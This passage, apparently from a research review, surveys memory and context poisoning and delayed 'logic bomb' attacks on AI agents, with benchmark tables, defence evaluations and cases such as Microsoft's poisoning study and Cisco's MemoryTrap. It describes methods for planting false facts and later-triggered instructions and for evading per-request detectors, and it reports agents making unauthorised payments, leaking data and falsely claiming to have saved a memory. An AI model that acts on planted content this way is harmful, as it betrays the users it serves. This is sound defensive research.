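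Looking at the agent's actions instead of the stored text may not separate the cases either. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a detector that used only the sequence of operations. On harmless sessions, it flagged every case in which the agent recalled something from memory before sending a message. Data theft through memory produces that sequence, but so does recalling a deadline and emailing the team about it. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design.

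An agent can also keep treating a standing order as valid after the authority behind it has ended. For example, the manager might let the office agent pay larger invoices without approval during two weeks' leave, then withdraw the permission. If later messages keep mentioning the old arrangement, the agent's notes may list it as current. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this with generated purchasing histories. When the history never repeated the withdrawn permission, 0.5% of the resulting memories granted false authority. The figure was 17.5% with two repetitions and 13.4% with four.

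Agents working from memories with false authority took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers substituted an accurate memory, they did so in one of 390 trials. Nobody had planted the false memories, so they are not logic bombs, although the agent's behaviour would look much the same.

### Time bombs, trained backdoors and context bombs

A time bomb, like Lin's, is a logic bomb triggered by a date or time. The idea doesn't fit agents well because a model has no clock. It can act on a date only if the date appears in its context, and something else, such as a user's request or a scheduled task, has to start the agent. Szczepaniak and colleagues list dates among the conditions an attacker could use, but they leave testing them to later work.

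A trained backdoor is conditional behaviour in the model's weights, put there by someone with access to the training data or the model file. The model behaves normally until it meets a certain input. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe their attack as a backdoor that needs no access to training, and the comparison is reasonable, since both stay dormant until triggered. The remedies differ, though, as they do for poisoned training data. Replacing the model would remove a trained backdoor but leave a planted note in place. Matsuoka accepts the term "contextual backdoor" for planted memories if the writer always states where the implant is.

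The rough test for context poisoning, running the same model with an empty memory and clean documents, can miss a trained backdoor. The backdoor's trigger may be a phrase in one of the original documents, so replacing them would stop the bad behaviour even though the model is compromised. A better test is to keep the request and documents that preceded the harm and delete only the suspect memory entry. An investigator can also give the full original context to an unrelated model. If that model misbehaves too, the context is enough to explain the harm, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive because models vary so much in how susceptible they are to poisoned context.

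Matsuoka's larger concern is a combination of these mechanisms, in which many agents carry the same dormant implant and one widely distributed trigger activates them all. Researchers have demonstrated the individual parts, but he found no public record of the whole sequence in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

Context bombing is a defence against an attacker's AI agent. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, describes how the security company Tracebit places short pieces of text, designed to make a language model refuse to continue, in decoy passwords and similar bait on a cloud account. When an attacker's agent breaks in and reads the bait, it often stops. In 152 attack runs with five models, the agent gained administrator rights in 57% of runs without the text and 5% of runs with it. Tracebit sells such decoys, so it has an interest in the result. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections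 for Defense*, notes that the technique works only on models with safety guardrails and expects more attackers to use models without them.

Despite its name, a context bomb is an immediate indirect prompt injection, not a logic bomb. The text may sit in the decoy for months, but it takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, with no later trigger, so *U* would be 1 in the first interaction. It also meets the working definition of context poisoning, because it acts against the wishes of the people the agent works for, in this case the intruders.

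### Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection

One group has proposed a formal name for the whole class and uses the phrase "logic bomb" in explaining it. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, describe attacks that place conditional instructions in an agent's memory, document store or tool outputs. They divide such an attack into four phases:

1. **Injection.** Hostile content enters through a user interface, an uploaded file or another input channel.
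2. **Storage.** The system keeps the content in memory, a vector database or another store, where it outlasts the session.
3. **Trigger.** A keyword, a user's role, a tool output or some other event meets the condition.
4. **Execution.** The model treats the stored content as a legitimate instruction and acts on it.

The first two phases correspond to Li and colleagues' planting stage and the other two to their trigger stage. Separating injection from storage helps defenders, who can check content when it arrives and again before the agent saves it. However, Atta and colleagues give no counterpart to the harm indicator, and their wider account of the attack allows immediate execution, so their term also covers attacks with no delay.

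They tested five models or chat services and reported how often each one executed the hostile instruction.

| System | Test cases | Executed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 68 | 70.8% |
| LLaMA 3 | 400 | 196 | 49.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 400 | 195 | 48.8% |
| Claude | 400 | 126 | 31.5% |
| ChatGPT | 405 | 61 | 15.1% |

The paper's main result is that 43% of test cases led to unsafe execution. That figure is the average of the five systems' rates, which gives Gemini's 96 cases the same weight as ChatGPT's 405. Of all 1,701 cases, 646 led to unsafe execution, or 38%. The abstract also gives the highest rate as 49%, on what it calls less-protected systems, although Gemini's rate was 70.8%.

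More importantly, it is unclear how many of the roughly 1,700 cases tested delay, the feature that distinguishes the proposed class. Atta and colleagues list delayed triggers among the things they tested but don't break down the results by type of attack. In a follow-up, *LPCI* (2025), Atta and several co-authors explain that they designed each case around a background story, a hostile instruction and a delayed trigger. However, the test software sent the instruction directly to the model in a single step, and another program classified the reply by looking for keywords. According to the follow-up, this avoided having to simulate the full sequence of sessions.

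If that description is accurate, the cases tested whether a model would comply with a hostile command it received directly, which is a precondition for the attack. They did not test delay, because nothing had to persist in memory and no condition had to be met. However, the papers describe one Mixtral case as the activation of a command from an earlier session, which is hard to reconcile with a single-step test.

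Atta and colleagues also report separate demonstrations on other services. In one, on the chat platform Poe, content from an earlier session set off an invoice approval. That would be a real instance of delay, but they don't say how many attempts it took. We therefore can't use the 43% to estimate how often logic bombs work against agents. The two-turn tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because they record the agent's actions before and after the trigger separately.

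## How the two attacks differ from direct prompt injection

Direct prompt injection means sending a hostile command straight to a model, as Atta and colleagues' test software apparently did. Context poisoning and logic bombs both differ from this. "Context poisoning" describes where the attacker's text is, and "logic bomb" describes when it takes effect, so the same content can be both, as with the false account number in the office agent's notes. A hostile instruction in an invoice that the agent obeys on opening the file is context poisoning but not a logic bomb, because it involves no delay.

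Logic bombs that are not also context poisoning are rarer. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) discusses agents that can create scheduled jobs on their owner's computer. If planted content leads an agent to create a harmful job, the computer later runs it without calling the model. The job is then a logic bomb in the traditional software sense, and the harm no longer depends on the agent's context.

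### Four kinds of attack compared

In direct injection, the adversary is a user of the model, according to MITRE's *Direct*. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists three parties in indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. In the table below, indirect injection is "immediate" if the agent acts on the hostile content during the same request in which it reads it.

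| | Direct injection | Immediate indirect injection | Context poisoning | Logic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text | The person using the model | An outsider whose content the agent reads | Usually an outsider, sometimes a user | Usually an outsider, sometimes a user |
| Where it sits | The user's message | A tool result or retrieved document | Documents, tool data, conversation history, memory or skills | Mostly conversation history, memory or skills |
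| When it acts | At once | During the request that brings it in | Whenever the agent uses it, at once or later | In a later request, when the trigger occurs |
| Whether a session reset removes it | Yes, unless the agent has saved it | Yes, but the agent may read the source again | Only from the conversation history | Only if the conversation history holds the sole copy |
| Where a detector could look | The user's message | Tool results and the actions that follow | Incoming content, writes to memory, and retrieved text | Writes to memory, stored entries, retrieved text, and the action at the trigger |

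Users appear in the last two columns because, according to MITRE's *Memory*, an adversary can plant memories through direct as well as indirect injection. MITRE D3FEND describes a similar case in which someone obtains a user's API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) and sends messages into that user's conversation threads.

The timing row measures from the moment the agent reads the content. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes hostile text that stays on a victim's system for a long time before any AI reads it. If the agent obeys such text as soon as it reads it, the attack is still immediate indirect injection, as it is with a context bomb.

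Session resets also matter in experiments. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) plants an instruction in one session, runs two harmless sessions, supplies the trigger in a fourth, and keeps each session's conversation history separate. Otherwise, the agent could read the instruction in the old conversation, and the experiment would measure ordinary injection in a long context. Real products may not separate sessions so cleanly, since a thread can continue across several.

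### The argument for separate classes

In 2025, Atta and colleagues called delayed, conditional attacks a new class of vulnerability. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about injections that cross from one session to another. For detection, a narrower claim matters more, namely that a test or defence covering only one request cannot show that an agent is safe from planted content.

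1. The attacker and the user are usually different people. In direct injection, a check on the user's message covers everything the attacker wrote. The furniture maker's bookkeeper is honest, so the same check would find nothing. However, this is equally true of immediate indirect injection, so it separates planted content only from the direct kind.
2. Planted content can outlast the request that brought it in. Xie and colleagues compare this to stored cross-site scripting, in which code that an attacker saves on a website runs later in other visitors' browsers. In 486 test cases, they exposed an agent to hostile content, ended the session, discarded the conversation, and made a harmless request in a new session. Across five models, the attacks reached their goal 42% of the time on average.
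3. In a logic bomb, the hostile input and the harm come in different requests. Some agents block certain tools during any turn in which untrusted data is in the context. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* warns that delaying an instruction until a later turn is one way around such a control. This premise doesn't hold for context poisoning that acts at once.
4. An agent that resists hostile content on first reading may still act on it later. Only experiments can establish this. The paired instructions that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested support it, and so do the results of Li and colleagues below.

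If all four premises hold, a good score on an ordinary injection test is little evidence that an agent will resist planted content that takes effect later. This conclusion is about testing and detection, and it holds even if the attacks use no new mechanism. If agents that resisted hostile content at first also resisted it later, the ordinary test would be enough, and the other differences would matter little in practice.

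### Overlap with indirect injection

One could object that these attacks don't need a new name, since most of them enter by indirect injection. Yang and colleagues model memory poisoning this way, as hostile text in a tool result that the agent then saves. *SoK* (2026), a paper that maps the forms of prompt injection, goes further. It defines the context as a system prompt, a user's message and a set of data segments, and calls an injection indirect if the attacker's text is in any data segment. Since memory contents count as data segments, an instruction in a poisoned note is an indirect injection when the agent reads it back, regardless of how it got there.

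Other sources also use the broader meaning of prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as either one-shot or persistent. MITRE's *Triggered* treats content activated by a later event as a type of prompt injection. Even the OWASP co-lead who presents persistence as the central issue in ASI06 calls one memory flaw "persistent prompt injection" in OWASP's article.

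Xie and colleagues reply that the labels belong to different dimensions. An injection can be direct or indirect, and its influence can end with the session or continue into later ones, which gives four combinations. Maloyan and Namiot also use two dimensions. The first is where the content persists, such as the context window, long-term memory, a skill or a file. The second is how far the trigger is removed from the planting. This depends on whether the trigger occurs in another session, comes through another channel, involves another person or runs outside the agent. They place single-request injection in one corner of the resulting grid and memory poisoning in another cell.

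This reply seems right, but it means the classes can overlap. Microsoft (2026) matched one promotional campaign to both context poisoning and prompt injection in ATLAS. The OWASP list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goals and for memory and context poisoning, but a single incident could involve both.

The objection also doesn't cover planted facts. Under the definition in *SoK*, an injection has to make the model treat the attacker's text as a high-authority instruction, and a false account number doesn't do that. Xie and colleagues, however, count false facts as prompt injection. In their tests, false facts reached the attacker's goal in 74% of runs, compared with 36% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 7% for attempts to change its preferences. A definition limited to instructions would therefore exclude the most successful type of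 attack they tested.

### Whether a detector can see the content at the trigger

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a poisoned note can influence a model only once the system loads it into the context. A detector could scan the note at that point, just as it would scan a web page. On this view, a logic bomb is indirect injection with the agent's memory as the source, and the delay doesn't hide the note from a detector.

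The objection mostly holds for content in the conversation history, because the original text is still there unless the agent has summarised it. A detector has less evidence when the content is in memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a fabricated memory that an assistant uses after the original malicious context has gone. A detector checking the office agent's notes on Thursday would find an account number, perhaps recorded in the agent's own words, but not the price list it came from.

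Li and colleagues argue that the request that triggers the harm contains no hostile observation of its own, so a defence that inspects each request separately may miss the attack. This holds for defences that exempt the agent's own memory from checking. In their benchmark, however, the agent fetches its memory through a tool call, and a detector could check the result like any other tool result.

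Xie and colleagues' results partly support the objection. The best of the four injection detectors they tried flagged 15% of cases when the content was planted and 36% when it reappeared, although the second figure covers only attacks that reached that stage. Checking content when it is used is therefore worthwhile, but a detector may still fail to recognise a poisoned note that it can read.

### Li and colleagues' benchmark

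Li and colleagues tested whether resistance within one request carries over to later ones. They wrote 474 base cases and made four versions of each, giving 1,896 instances. In one version, the agent encounters hostile content in a tool result, and the attack has to succeed before the agent finishes that request. In the other three, the content enters the session context (the conversation history), memory or a reusable skill during the first request, and a harmless second request triggers the attack.

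The three attack strategies plant different content: an instruction for the agent to carry out later, an instruction that needs information from the user, or a corrupted fact. The intended harms include unauthorised payments, account takeovers, unsafe commands to connected devices and leaks of private data.

The agents worked in a sandbox with 330 tools simulated by another language model. Fixed rules determined success by checking which tools the agent called and what values it passed to them. Two people who independently judged 100 runs agreed on 97. But when they reviewed the scoring rules for 100 cases, both judged 9 of the rules to be incorrect, so small differences between the results may not be meaningful.

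Li and colleagues call the single-request version "direct", but the hostile text arrives in a tool result, so it is immediate indirect injection. The benchmark does not test direct prompt injection in the usual sense. The paper's averages include the single-request version, which lowers them to 27%, 24% and 46%. The means below cover only the three kinds of persistent state.

| Planted content | Single-request baseline | Session context | Memory | Skills | Mean of the three states |
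|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% | 33% |
| An instruction that needs information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 32% |
| A corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% | 56% |

Across all cases and models, about 8% of the immediate attacks and 40% of the delayed ones succeeded. This is good evidence that early resistance doesn't carry over, but two features of the design probably widen the gap.

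The versions differ in wording as well as timing. Li and colleagues adapted the text of the baseline attack from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, and refined the planting templates on a separate model over up to three rounds. Some of the difference may therefore come from better-written attacks.

The test agent also has instructions to review all its memory at the start of every request, so it is very likely to find a planted note. Many real agents only search for entries that match the request. Xie and colleagues found that material an agent loads automatically always reached the later context, while material it had to retrieve reached it only about half the time.

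Corrupted facts worked best overall, in line with Xie and colleagues' result. The agent wrote the false information to memory or a skill in 68% of runs, and 73% of those writes led to harm. In one simulated online shop, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product in the single-request version of the attack. In the other version, the attacker corrupted the session context first. When the user later asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the one whose number the attacker had supplied. The agent used the right tool for the user's request, so a check on tool choice alone would not have caught the attack.

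Attacks that needed more information from the user almost never succeeded within a single request. But over the three states, agents obtained everything they needed in 51% of runs and completed the harmful action in 62% of those. The user was played by a language model instructed to cooperate. A real bookkeeper might refuse or ask why the agent needed the information, so these rates could be too high.

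Planted instructions often did not stop agents from completing the user's task. When the instruction was meant to be carried out later, agents completed everything the user had asked for in 78% of runs, counting runs where the attack failed. A normal result would therefore give the user little reason to suspect an attack.

### Differences between models

Success rates varied widely between the seven models. In the table below, the baseline combines all three kinds of content, and the other columns are averages over session context, memory and skills.

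| Model | Single-request baseline | Instruction for later | Instruction needing information | Corrupted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17% | 60% | 67% | 79% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 9% | 42% | 63% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 51% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2% | 24% | 27% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 23% | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 1% | 6% | 2% | 36% |

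The baseline gives some indication of the later risk, since Gemini-3-Flash did worst on both, but it is not reliable enough for choosing a model. For instructions to be carried out later, Gemini-3.1-Pro had a lower baseline rate than DeepSeek-R1 (6% against 18%) but a much higher rate when the instruction was in a skill (93% against 57%). GPT-5.4 never carried out an instruction left in the session context, yet it carried out 35% of those in memory and a similar share of those in skills. Qwen3.5-Flash resisted nearly all planted instructions but used corrupted facts from the session context in 80% of cases.

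Developers have since released stronger models than these seven, and the benchmark included none of Anthropic's. Greater capability alone may not help. Li and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family, and the largest model was the most vulnerable to every kind of content. On corrupted facts, the rate was 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller models were often poor at saving or retrieving anything, which probably protected them.

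Success also depended on the type of trigger. In a separate test on the two Qwen3.5 models, instructions in the session context succeeded in 12% of cases when the trigger was a particular tool call. The rates were between 64% and 88% when the trigger was a cue in the user's wording, such as a mention of a deadline or a place. With 50 cases for each type of cue, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance. The main benchmark used tool-call triggers for session context, so its 27% success rate for instructions there may understate the risk.

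### New sessions and longer delays

In the main tests, the request right after planting contained the trigger. Li and colleagues then took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus or Qwen3.5-Flash had saved the planted content but had not done the intended harm, and gave the agent another trigger in a new session. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded among all cases in which the agent saved the planted content, before and after the extra session.

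| Planted content | State | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction for later | Memory | 41.0% → 85.6% | 8.5% → 18.3% |
| Instruction for later | Skills | 27.2% → 28.6% | 7.1% → 8.9% |
| Instruction needing information | Memory | 29.1% → 41.1% | 10.5% → 10.5% |
| Instruction needing information | Skills | 57.2% → 61.4% | 12.5% → 12.5% |
| Corrupted fact | Memory | 60.7% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 57.1% |
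| Corrupted fact | Skills | 91.7% → 93.6% | 100% → 100% |

The attacker added nothing between the sessions, so content that looked like a failed attack could still do harm. Qwen3.5-Flash saved few corrupted facts to skills, and the attack had already succeeded in all of those cases, so there were none to retry.

These increases reflect both the new session and the attack's second chance to work. Li and colleagues don't report how often another trigger in the original session would have worked. The results do show that a reset doesn't remove the threat once the agent has saved the content. If the furniture maker restarted its agent after a suspicious email, the account number would still be in the notes.

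Delaying the trigger weakened attacks through session context more than those through memory or skills. Li and colleagues tested corrupted facts on Qwen3.5-Plus with delays of up to 20 interactions. The success rate fell from 63% to 41% for session context, but only from 49% to 43% for memory and from 69% to 63% for skills. Old messages seem to lose influence as a conversation grows, whereas the agent keeps returning to its memory and skills.

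### A test outside the simulator

An agent might be less careful with a simulated mailbox than with a real one. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the attacks in OpenCode, an agent framework whose tools really searched the web, changed files, queried databases and sent data to a local server. The business data was synthetic, and each task ran in an isolated workspace.

Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each attempted the same 150 tasks, 50 for each kind of planted content. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.5-Plus carried out more of the instructions meant for later (46% against 18%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 used more of the corrupted facts (74% against 60%) and carried out more of the instructions that needed information from the user (26% against 14%).

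Qwen3.5-Plus averaged about 37% across the same three kinds of content in the simulator. The tasks were different, so the close match may be partly luck, but the simulated tools are unlikely to be the main cause of the vulnerability.

### Three defences

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the models, with 450 instances for each. The simplest adds instructions to the agent's prompt to follow the current request and treat tool results and stored notes as possibly invalid. The second uses LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to check each tool result and attach a warning if it seems unsafe. The third, a runtime guard, uses another classifier, AgentDoG, to check tool results and block unsafe writes to memory and skills.

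| Defence | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 14.7% | 31.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 18.0% | 20.2% | 34.2% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Warnings on tool results | 22.0% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Runtime guard | 16.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% | 16.4% |

The runtime guard did best overall, cutting the attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%. The rules took almost no effort to add and more than halved the rate on DeepSeek-R1, but barely lowered it on Qwen3.5-Plus. A firm would need to test a defence with its own model before relying on it.

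The two guards use different classifiers, so the runtime guard may have outperformed the other because its classifier is better at recognising hostile text, not because it checks writes. A check on writes also can't stop attacks through the session context, which made up a third of the instances, because that content stays in the conversation without any separate write.

Li and colleagues don't break these results down by kind of content, so it is unclear whether any of the defences helped much against corrupted facts. They also don't report the defences' false-positive rates, so the furniture maker couldn't tell from the results how many genuine changes to suppliers' details the runtime guard would stop its agent from saving.

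## Memory poisoning found in current assistants

There is good evidence of attempts to poison the memory of current assistants and a lot of evidence that these assistants are vulnerable, but very little evidence about harm, such as users losing money or data. An attempt, such as one by a company, can fail, and an attack that works in a researcher's test can depend on conditions that rarely occur in practice, so neither shows that anyone was harmed.

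### Attempts by companies

The best evidence of real-world attempts is *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which Microsoft published in February 2026. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts meant to plant a promotional note in an assistant's memory and traced them to 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

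The prompts all came from real businesses, not criminals. Most asked the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source in future, and the most aggressive added full marketing copy. They came with links and buttons that offered to summarise a page, and they reached the assistant as if the user had typed them. A defence that treats only documents and tool results as untrusted would therefore have missed them.

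The figure of 50 is the number of different prompts, not of people who clicked or memories that changed, and it excludes links that never appeared in email. Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gives no success rate. It also says that some previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories, but it shows almost nothing about how often they succeed.

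Microsoft's study opens with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted note. It also describes a hypothetical small business that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency. When Microsoft writes "This isn't a thought experiment" after the first example, it is referring to the attempts to plant such notes. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, gives the number of companies as more than 50, which is apparently a count of prompts rather than companies.

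Microsoft advises firms to search email and chat messages for words about remembering or trust in links to assistants. This should work well on the prompts Microsoft found, since all of them included an open request for a lasting effect. But a match shows only that someone received a link. To find out whether an assistant stored the note, the user has to look through its saved memories, which most assistants allow.

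### A weakness in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated a weakness called MemoryTrap, which let them alter the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code so that the change lasted across projects, sessions and restarts of the computer. No victims have been reported. In a harmless first test, the agent began every reply with a phrase the researchers had chosen. They then asked a poisoned agent where to keep an API key. It recommended putting the key in the project's source code, argued against the safer options and gave no warning.

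In the version Cisco tested, the software loaded the beginning of each memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated it as highly authoritative. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco's post is undated, but Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) described the problem as fixed by mid-April.

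The change gives stored notes less authority, but it doesn't stop someone from altering them. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the risk but gives no results from a repeat test.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the user of the computer fully trusted. In its view, programs running with the user's permissions may change the agent's settings and memory, and users are responsible for checking the software they install. Cisco's demonstration did depend on the user approving an installation from an untrusted project. Anthropic's position is reasonable, since malicious software on a developer's machine can do serious damage without an AI agent. But poisoned memory can outlast the project it came from, and the harm then looks like ordinary advice from a tool the developer trusts.

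The accounts of MemoryTrap are not independent of one another. A co-lead of OWASP's ASI06 entry, who works at Cisco and took part in the research, wrote the OWASP article that presents MemoryTrap as a clear case of ASI06. Help Net Security's piece is an interview with Idan Habler, who co-wrote Cisco's post. Anthropic's decision to change the product is better confirmation. Help Net Security describes poisoned memory spreading between users, but Cisco's post demonstrates persistence for one user and mentions spread to colleagues only as a possibility.

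### Evidence of harm

A brief search of the news up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a poisoned memory harming a real user, though such cases may exist. Most of the coverage described warnings and demonstrations. In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. In November, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, was still reporting researchers' warnings.

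Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026) states that evidence of widespread commercial exploitation "remains absent". Quasa is a freelancing platform that republishes technology news, so its judgement is weak evidence. It is compatible with Microsoft's study, though, because many companies can attempt memory poisoning even if it rarely works.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* cites a June 2026 TechCrunch report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. The paper uses the incident to show how easily false information can mislead an agent, but does not describe it as memory poisoning.

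Some harm would probably go unnoticed. If a planted note makes an assistant favour a worse supplier, the user sees only the recommendation. A stolen payment would be obvious, but someone would still have to examine the agent's memory to learn why the money went to the wrong account.

### Storing, retrieving and using a false memory

Controlled studies can measure what Microsoft could not. *Hidden in Memory*, on the programme of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, separates three stages that an attack must complete: the assistant stores a false memory, retrieves it in a later session, and uses it as the attacker intended.

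To test storage, the researchers paired 700 documents, such as news articles, court decisions and emails, with false memories about the user. Of these memories, 500 were false preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change how an agent acts. The researchers counted a success only if a language model judged that the stored entry kept the intended meaning. In one arrangement the assistant wrote its own memories, and in the other a separate program read the conversation and decided what to keep.

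| Model | Preferences and beliefs: assistant writes | Preferences and beliefs: separate program writes | Agent actions: assistant writes | Agent actions: separate program writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
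| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

These rates depend heavily on the attack. An older attack, which the researchers adapted for comparison, planted a false preference or belief in GPT-5.5's memory in only 4.2% of cases. A developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model fairly safe.

The results also depend on the software around the model. In a separate test of 100 cases, the researchers gave three of the models one another's system prompts, memory tools and document formats. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the GPT-style setup, 3% with the Claude-style setup and 1% with the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 36% of cases with its own setup and 77% with the GPT-style one. Some of these setups used leaked or reconstructed prompts, so the real products may behave differently.

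For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the false memories and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the user's new requests were related to the false memory and half were not. When a separate model chose which memories to load, it loaded the false memory for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. Vector matching, by contrast, returned the false memory for nearly every unrelated agent task.

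In the paper's main result, false memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests where the task was related to the memory and the agent had already retrieved it. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6–17%. The abstract on the conference's website gives 60–89% as a share of successful injections instead of successful retrievals. The difference is small for related tasks because retrieval almost always worked.

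Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives the share of all attempts that succeed. The next table shows this share for memories meant to change an agent's actions, with related requests. It covers 100 cases for each of five models, so the storage rates differ somewhat from those for the full set.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
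| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears far safer than the other models almost entirely because it stored only three of the 100 false memories. It retrieved and acted on all three. When the researchers planted false memories directly, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks. It also did much worse with false preferences and beliefs, where 52% of attempts succeeded overall, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4.

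A false memory that the user prefers some brand is the closest counterpart to the notes in Microsoft's study. Such memories had at least a slight influence on 41.5% of later conversations, averaged over six models and over related and unrelated requests. Microsoft's study gives no success rate, and this figure can't replace one, because the researchers who measured it had already put the memories in place.

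They also tried some of the attacks on the companies' public websites, checking only whether the assistants stored the false memory. ChatGPT and Claude each stored it in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes claimed to have saved a memory that never appeared in its list. The test included only attacks that had already worked in the lab, so it confirms that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't show how often attacks would succeed.

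### Instructions as a defence

The researchers then tested whether extra instructions could protect the assistants. A short warning against saving things based on a document gave GPT-5.5 little protection, and it still stored 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. A longer set of instructions, which an optimisation program had refined using examples of failures, cut this to 1.2%. The longer instructions cut Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but it rose again to 64.6% when the attack could adapt to the defence.

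In a follow-up test, the two models given the longer instructions still saved everything that users directly asked them to remember, in 60 requests each. This is a narrow test of usefulness, because the instructions tell an assistant to save something only when the user explicitly asks. The furniture maker's office agent, for example, would no longer note a supplier's delivery days from a price list. That might hardly matter for a personal chatbot, but it would make an office agent's memory much less useful.

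### Poisoning through email and calendars

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, from July 2026, examines an agent that manages a user's email and calendar. The attacker can send messages to the user but has no access to the agent or its memory. The researchers combined five memory systems with four fairly small models and ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times on every combination. Before each attack, the agent's memory held 32 invented emails and calendar events covering five days of office life.

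The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of runs and acted on it in about 60%. Harmful outcomes included sending confidential messages to an outsider and doing things the user had not authorised. Everything was simulated, so this is again a demonstrated weakness. The attacker had also anticipated the user's later request, so the 60% is comparable to the results for related requests in *Hidden in Memory*.

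ExpeL, a system that stores records of past tasks, was the least vulnerable, with rates of 28–63% depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples rather than facts. But it followed a standard prompt injection from an older benchmark in 92% of cases, while most of the other systems almost never did.

Some of the attacks were written as orders, and the others as false statements of fact or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught none of them. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the others. Dash and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop when they tested PromptArmor on weak-signal content.

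*Hidden in Memory* reports a far better result for a scanner that checks documents before the assistant reads them. The best model flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the harmless ones. However, the poisoned documents contained openly worded instructions from 20 templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well a scanner would catch politely stated falsehoods.

### AM-Sentry and its cost

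*When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a defence called AM-Sentry, which has two parts. A saving policy determines what may enter memory, and a retrieval screen checks stored entries again before the agent uses them. The saving policy has three levels of strictness.

At the strictest level, a language model scores each possible entry from 0 to 1 on seven points, with higher scores being safer. If the score for vulnerability, meaning the potential to cause harm, is below 0.6, the policy rejects the entry at once. Otherwise it calculates

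*F* = 0.6*C* + 0.4*N*

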